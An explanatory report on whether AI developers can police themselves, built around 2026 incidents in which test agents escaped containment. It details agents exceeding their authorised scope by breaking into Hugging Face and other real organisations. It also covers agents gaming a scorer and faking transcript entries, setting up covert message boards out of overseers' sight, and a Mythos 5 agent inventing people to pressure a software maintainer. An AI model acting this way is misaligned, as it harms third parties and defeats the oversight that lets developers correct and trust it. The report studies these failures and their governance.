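# Whether AI developers can police themselves, and the case for control by users and third parties

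## Who controls a frontier model, and why a developer's word may not be enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. These models write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The company that trains such a model is its *developer*, or lab. The person, company or state body that uses the model is the *operator*. Anyone who is neither, such as an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator, is a *third party*.

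Developers train and test their models, decide when to release them and, for most customers, run them. Outsiders learn about this work mostly from what the developer publishes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, describes self-reporting without outside verification as the only accountability mechanism behind developers' voluntary commitments. That description dates from April, before the European Union's enforcement powers over these companies began in August. Whether outsiders have good reason to accept this arrangement depends first on what a developer controls.

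### The points of control

Control of a model depends first on who has its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to behave differently. Many leading developers keep their weights private and sell access to a *hosted model*, which runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The operator sends requests over a network and receives answers. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the weights, and the operator can run the model on its own servers.

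The developer of a hosted model builds *safeguards* around it: refusals trained into the model, filters that screen requests, and monitoring for abuse. It also decides which logs of customers' requests to keep. These decisions affect customers' work considerably. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He estimated that the filters for biology, cybersecurity and AI development fired on roughly 5% of ordinary requests, which a less capable model then answered. Customers who disliked these terms could pick another model, but they could not change the terms.

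Before a model is released, *evaluation* tests what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Launch decisions can depend on these tests, and Anthropic itself has written that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Testers sometimes switch off the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. They then rely more on *containment*, the technical limits that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems. Containment can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

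The developer makes the judgement call on whether to release a model. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (an S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public). Shutdown is the last point of control, and it is where hosted models differ most from those with downloadable weights. The developer of a hosted model can cut off one customer or all of them, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

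| Control point | Hosted model | Open-weight model run by its operator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Operator, and everyone else with a copy |
| Servers | Developer or cloud company | Operator |
| Safeguards | Developer; the operator can add its own | Operator, who can keep, replace or remove the developer's |
| Logs | Developer or cloud company, within the contract | Operator |
| Evaluation | Developer, plus outsiders to whom it gives access | Developer before publication, anyone afterwards |
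| Containment | Developer during its tests; operator within its own systems | Developer before publication, operator afterwards |
| Release | Developer | Developer, once and for good |
| Shutdown | Developer or cloud company, for everyone | Operator, for its own copy only |

The developer still influences how a downloaded model behaves. The operator who downloads it gets whatever the developer trained into it, and often has only the developer's account of how the training went.

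### The argument against relying on the developer alone

Suppose that a developer writes its own safety rules, judges for itself whether it has met them, and lets nobody else verify the answer. The argument against trusting this arrangement has four premises:

1. The developer profits from release.
2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone who could check it.
3. The developer can rewrite its own rules.
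4. The developer does not bear all the harm if it gets things wrong.

A developer's word alone therefore gives outsiders too little reason to expect that the company will hold a model back when doing so is expensive. Even a sincere company with the same incentives would struggle to prove its sincerity.

Developers themselves concede much of the first premise. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier comes with a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic released another model ten days after he published that call for a slower pace. *Frontier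 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside developers to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Amodei has been just as frank about the second premise. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). Readers usually cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether somebody softened a bad result. The premise is only comparative, though, so a developer may know more than everyone else and still not know enough. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, raises the possibility that models recognise tests more often than researchers believe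 and behave differently in them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to a model's danger, illustrates the third premise. One threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help people trying to make novel biological or chemical weapons. In version 3.3, Anthropic narrowed it to models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening, since a model now has to be more capable to cross the threshold. He also notes that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the report published with its new model. No outsider had to agree to the change, though there can be good reasons to move such a threshold, because knowledge of the risks changes quickly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the central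 principle of the whole policy is trust, since the company can change its contents at any time.

A company can lose at most what it owns, so any damage beyond that falls on other people. Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, more than most companies could pay. Brundage and colleagues add that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, so victims could not count on insurance either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued for light regulation because the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the benefits. A columnist replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that it is not safe to let people in Altman's position strike that balance.

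*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These scores rest on what the companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but much better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

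### What developers can say in reply

Hatheway (2026), who favours independent testing, accepts in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build them. David Victor, a professor of public policy, argues for self-regulation on the same grounds in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear firms set up an institute through which their experts inspected one another's plants. Victor, who sits on its advisory board, credits it with nearly five decades of safer operation. He argues that it worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than no review.

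This is a good argument about who should staff an inspection, but it gives much less support to a company that inspects only itself. The nuclear engineers examined other firms' plants, and Victor wants a scheme that includes every big AI firm, has real independence, and is backed by a government that could credibly step in, though he doubts that the American government still can. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models while they run, makes a similar distinction. It rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest of its four scenarios, but an industry consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors falls outside that scenario and could do better.

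Amodei's preferred reply is reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and other companies then adopt it. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. Anthropic has also made choices at real cost, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies, as Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an otherwise critical piece. But a developer's reputation depends only on what people can see, which is a return to the second premise. Reputation is also partly shared. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole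 industry, so a careless firm's rivals would bear some of the harm it causes.

Lina Khan points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection rules already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let lawsuits against them go ahead. So the fourth premise is too strong if it means that developers bear none of the harm. How much they bear depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to them and how much they then have to pay. AI professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that companies often treat fines as an acceptable risk. Some thought that banning a company from the activity would deter it more.

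### When a promise is credible

Reputation and liability both work by imposing a loss on a developer that breaks a promise. A promise is *credible* when outsiders can expect the developer to keep it even when it would gain by breaking it. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking the promise, *C* what it loses if someone finds out, and *p* the chance that someone does. Breaking the promise is worth *G* − *pC* on average, so the promise is credible when *p* is greater than *G*/*C*.

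A hypothetical developer has promised to finish a month of safety tests before every release. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would gain the developer $100 million. Getting caught would cost it $400 million in lost customers, damages and fines. The promise therefore holds only if the chance of discovery exceeds 100/400, or 25%.

If leaks and accidents alone would expose 10% of such breaches, skipping the tests is worth 100 − 40 = 60 million dollars on average, and nobody should rely on the promise. If an outside evaluator also sees the test records and would report half of the breaches that otherwise stay hidden, the chance of discovery rises to 10% plus half of the remaining 90%, or 55%. Skipping the tests then loses 120 million dollars on average. Even an evaluator who exposed only a little over one in six hidden breaches would make skipping the tests unprofitable.

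But a finding counts only if it becomes public. If the developer could strike three quarters of the evaluator's findings from the report, the chance of discovery would fall to about 21% and cheating would be profitable again. This is why it matters how far Anthropic and OpenAI may control what outside evaluators publish, a dispute reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A larger penalty could also deter cheating, but if the chance of discovery stayed at 10%, *C* would have to exceed 1 billion dollars.

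This arithmetic leaves out several things. It assumes that the developer knows it is breaking the promise, but a model that behaves well only under test could deceive its developer too, and no penalty deters a failure that the company has not noticed. It ignores conscience, although some people keep promises even at a loss. It assumes that discovery always leads to punishment. It also omits the third premise, since a developer that rewrites the promise before it comes due collects the 100 million without breaking anything. Finally, *C* includes only the developer's own loss, so the threshold is still 25% even if the skipped tests would have prevented 5 billion dollars of damage to other people.

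### Two remedies

*Third-party checking* lets someone independent test the developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. Checking addresses the second premise, and it also weakens the temptation in the first because it makes discovery more likely. It can expose a change in the rules, but it cannot prevent one unless a law or a contract gives the checker that power.

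*Operator control*, or operator sovereignty, is the operator's power to decide how its AI system runs, what happens to its data and whether it keeps access. Operators usually get this control by running an open-weight model on their own servers. This answers the third premise, but only for that operator, because a developer that changes its terms, filters or data policy cannot alter a copy that someone else is running. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral AI, makes a related case in ABC Color, warning that two or three companies could end up controlling the technology and that Europe would have to import it. He competes with those companies, so he has an interest in making this argument.

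Neither remedy resolves the problem in the fourth premise, and operator control can make it worse. An operator who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may profit while strangers bear the harm, just as a developer could. Liability and insurance address that problem more directly, and audits could help by giving insurers information they can use to set premiums.

Either remedy can exist without the other. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines even if no third party has ever examined it. A hosted model can pass a thorough audit while its customers still cannot stop the developer from reading their logs, changing the filters or ending the service.

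## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An *agent* is a model that works on a long task with tools such as a command line. OpenAI has called this the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI set up the test, built the containment and ran the monitoring, so it had several chances to notice the problem before anyone else could.

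### The test and its missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a given vulnerability to break into a piece of software. It proves that it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to read only after breaking in.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that those products have, OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The internal model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for teamwork between agents, accounted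 for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

With the filters off, OpenAI relied heavily on containment. The agents had no direct internet connection and could install software only through Artifactory, a third-party package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Many research workloads shared a single login to it.

Some ExploitGym tasks are also impossible because the named vulnerability does not let an attacker in. The benchmark's makers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and training that favoured persistence had days to look for another way to pass.

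### Warnings before the break-in

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent that needed files it could not reach tried to get out through the package store. It failed, but found that it could leave a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found the notes and began to answer, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

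On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the store offline, removed the shared login and reported the flaw to the vendor. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or the significance of agents talking to one another. The company had fixed the security hole the agents used without addressing their tendency to look for holes.

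After about a day, on 8 July, the agents got back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed publicly, and it posted them for the others. The next day agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data and then to run their commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production machines or processes, took more credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories.

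### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and went public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. By then the company had told the police and had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. Its investigators, who used an open-weight model on their own servers, eventually recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the technical timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

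OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, unusual activity around the package store set off OpenAI's own alarm, and responders began shutting down ExploitGym. The activity came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

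On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its intruder, and its records of the attack included OpenAI's server name. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

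The next day OpenAI (2026) said so publicly. Its statement credited OpenAI's security team with having "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate about the activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had also caught the break-in. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect that activity to the break-in. In late July Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points. OpenAI had helped with the longer document and was still investigating, but at that point the victim had given outsiders a fuller account than the developer had.

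OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran this test itself, with hindsight, and in June an alert did reach the right people, who let the run continue. The more relevant reform may be a new rule that staff should pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

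### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The three took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

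OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed. The evidence was the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning.

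About 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% took part. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents whose reasoning mentioned alerting a human, but found none that tried to do so.

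Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer would judge their transcripts. This contradicts OpenAI's first account, in July, that the models broke in to get the test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and passed.

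In the report it published the same day, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two accounts partly overlap, as the agents did download private files from a closely related benchmark. But the difference matters for prevention, because a developer worried about stolen answers would guard them more closely, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers.

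"Motive" here means the purpose the agents gave for the attack in their written reasoning. They need not have wanted anything as a person would. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, has objected to a popular retelling of the incident as the rise and fall of "AI civilisations". Her objection is fair, but it does not undermine the investigators' account of the motive, because the agents' reasoning and actions point to the scorer whatever is going on inside the model.

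### What the investigators could not check

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at around 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search, some of which had been in the first batch. They could now trace 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

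The larger set also changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case looked like a small experiment, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed better fakes, because those would be hard to spot.

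No human could have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught late. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that their own tools had deliberately deceived them.

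This affects some numbers more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from the board itself. The figure of about 700 attackers is better read as an estimate, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having sorted the transcripts correctly. There is a smaller doubt about the board's records, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to its systems to alter them. The investigators think significant tampering is unlikely.

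The agreement with OpenAI also put a good deal out of bounds:

- the message boards and internet access during training in May
- the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure
- whether the same agents had broken into other targets for unrelated reasons
- how well the safeguards worked, and how much damage the attack did
- how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern
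- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair

The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI's account is therefore the only explanation available for why staff let the June run continue.

### An inquiry on the developer's terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private draft had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to 30, and they paraphrased others. It also removed some quantities and some context about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. Its comments also led to corrections and changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

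The obvious criticism is that the subject of an inquiry should not edit it. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, in their opinion piece *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better ‘hugging face’ investigation*, call for an agency that can fully investigate AI incidents. An agency with legal powers could choose its own questions and return without an invitation.

Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But its effect may matter more than the cuts, because readers can see where OpenAI removed a number but not where an investigator chose a milder word.

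The terms did let the investigators state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them say so in the text, and they stated that it had not. This protection makes it much harder for a developer to hide a finding. However, it only covers information that was important to the investigators' conclusions, and those conclusions answer the seven agreed questions.

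Although the inquiry was limited, it challenged OpenAI's explanation of the attack and established that the first batch of transcripts was seriously incomplete. OpenAI responded by handing over more, when it could have let the report appear with a warning about missing data. It also gave the investigators over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. The report came out about six weeks after the attack, and an official inquiry with stronger powers might well have taken longer. In August 2026, the public was clearly better off with the investigation than it would have been with OpenAI's report alone. The investigators did not attempt to audit OpenAI's safety practices.

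### Bad design, bad supervision or a bad model

Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI blames such incidents on poor design and supervision, and much of OpenAI's evidence supports him. The company gave the agents impossible tasks, a shared login and a package store through which supposedly isolated agents could pass messages. Its staff saw the warning signs and restarted the tests anyway. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test, although a long-running agent can acquire new capabilities as it runs. He thinks each such change should prompt a new decision about whether the task may continue.

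Mensch's reading does not fully account for the model's behaviour. The same research model would presumably have caused less trouble in a better-built test, but its agents still continued an attack that they had recognised as out of scope. OpenAI traced part of this to training. In one case an agent gained access to the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the model. This is probably a design fault too, but unlike a badly configured package store, a fault in how a developer trains its models can follow them out of the test environment.

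OpenAI says its products have protections that the test lacked. In its own preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover the effect of these safeguards. The result is encouraging for customers, but it does not help a company in Hugging Face's position. In McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026), Simon Blanchette, who teaches management there, argues that safety tests can shift risk onto third parties who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of a test it had no say in.

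### Detection and the Medicare case

OpenAI's staff or tools picked up warning signs before the attack, in May, June and early July. The company was weaker at recognising that these pointed to one problem and at telling someone who would stop the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its detection of the break-in itself was much worse. OpenAI took nine days after the first leak from Hugging Face's servers to realise that its own agents were involved, and Hugging Face supplied part of the proof.

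Access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took longer to discover. It happened in June 2026 and was discovered in August, at least a month and possibly close to three months later. The Australian government was not notified until September. These dates do not show how serious the access was or why nobody found it sooner, but they suggest that the nine days in July were not the worst case, and that an affected organization may not be told as soon as the access is discovered.

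We can infer little from these two cases about how often such failures occur. If people discover half of all failures, the best guess at the true number is 4, but if they discover only one in twenty, it is 40. We can't tell from either case what share people discover. The cases they do discover are also unlikely to be typical. The Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to notice because it involved thousands of actions against a company with good monitoring. A quieter intrusion into a small firm's server might never be noticed.

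The 700 agents shared a message board and copied one another's methods, so they amount to one large failure. Counting them as 700 separate failures would make the problem look far more frequent than the evidence supports. OpenAI said in its 28 July update that its review had found a few accounts that models had entered during other evaluations, but nothing comparable in severity or scale. This is relevant evidence, although the review was still under way and OpenAI alone was counting incidents.

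A proper estimate would need a random sample of test and training runs, a common definition of a failure, and a check on how many failures the search misses. OpenAI has the data to start from, since it has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. It has also published graphs of how certain kinds of misbehaviour rose during a training run that fed into the research model. Nobody outside the company has yet checked those graphs or seen the same figures for its other models.

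## Tests run by outsiders that also reached real systems

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but the events of 2026 give little reason to think that handing such tests to an outside specialist would solve the problem. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that a single contractor had built. A British government institute lost control of some of its own tests in the same summer.

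### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have got online, and found six in which a model got into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved a test environment run by Irregular, a security firm that developers hire to test their models' hacking ability.

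The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither side knew about the connection.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real site and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet,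 but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it worked out that the company was not part of the exercise.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing, and the earliest of these break-ins dated from April. US Representative Casar complains in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have detected the break-ins (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). The criticism is fair, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, although it did so before any victim complained.

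The search also missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January, again in an Irregular test. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant records, and in August, while collecting material for METR to review, it discovered that the agent had overlooked many of them, including those of this break-in. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), the company said it had rushed under pressure to disclose quickly, and admitted that it had trusted Claude's search with little evidence beyond Claude's own account. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four.

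In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then found a way into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its computing allowance.

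### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Some developers told the public much sooner than others.

| Developer | When it knew | When it confirmed the case publicly | Delay | Who made the case public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first three cases) | 24 July | 30 July | 6 days | Anthropic |
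| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days | OpenAI |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | About a week | The Information |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | About seven weeks | The Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI's case closely resembled Anthropic's. A model broke into a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, OpenAI (2026) explained.

The Meta case became public when unnamed sources told Mann that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed a break-in and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. It promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), but would not give NPR (2026) further details of what the model had done.

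Google's three break-ins happened in May. In one, a Gemini model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it used login details it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google stayed quiet because it considered the intrusions harmless and did not count them as misalignment (a model pursuing something its developer did not intend). Google made sure the three companies knew. But it alone judged whether the intrusions were harmless, and its silence hid that a fault already known at three developers had also affected a fourth.

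Irregular's own account contributed to that impression. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, the firm wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but anyone reading the post in August would have assumed that the list of affected developers was complete.

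The post also attributes the problem to a single test scenario with an unlucky company name. That fits the OpenAI and Google cases, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three cases. The common factor across the cases is the open internet connection.

### The UK institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. From 25 to 28 July, it had seven models attack two simulated computer networks in 122 runs to compare the networks. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

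In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people, organisations or services. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious sequence, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

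The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff shut down every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. It published its account on 4 August.

### Why the counts are not a rate for ordinary use

AISI's ten runs out of 122 come to about 8%, while Irregular puts its own incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI included failed attempts and Irregular was describing actual intrusions. But a gap of more than 800 times also suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the tests are set up.

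AISI's set-up made misbehaviour more likely in several ways. Mistakes in some of the task instructions led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and even in that one the agent used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

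Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a count of ordinary sessions, which have the usual filters on and mostly involve no request to break into anything. Neither AISI nor Irregular has such a count. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the first three cases. This is plausible, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it.

Even a very low rate of real intrusions matters to testers. Irregular says checking a model before release usually takes at least thousands of simulations. If a firm ran 5,000 simulations for each of ten models, and 1 in 10,000 ended in a real intrusion, it should expect five.

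### Who was responsible

Irregular chose the company name and ran the environment with the open connection. Anthropic wrote the instructions that wrongly ruled out internet access and ran the models without their usual filters. It also broke the abort command in the January case, and it failed for months to notice the earlier break-ins, even though it had records of them. Neither company checked the connection before testing began or watched the runs closely enough.

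It is less clear whether the connection was open by mistake. Irregular says it was, but a source told Axios, in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the environment had internet access to make the test realistic, and that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on how such tests should run. If the source is right, the environment worked as its builder intended, but nobody had made sure that the customer understood this. Irregular now plans to document every test's set-up with its customers, which would address a misunderstanding at least as well as a configuration error.

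Meta's statement blamed Irregular for the error. In a US Senate letter about the case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) replied that "misconfigurations" with testing partners are unacceptable when the stakes are this high. Anthropic said that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the better attitude, because a developer picks its contractor, can insist on proof that a network is closed, and can allow more time. Irregular says its usual turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for careful checks.

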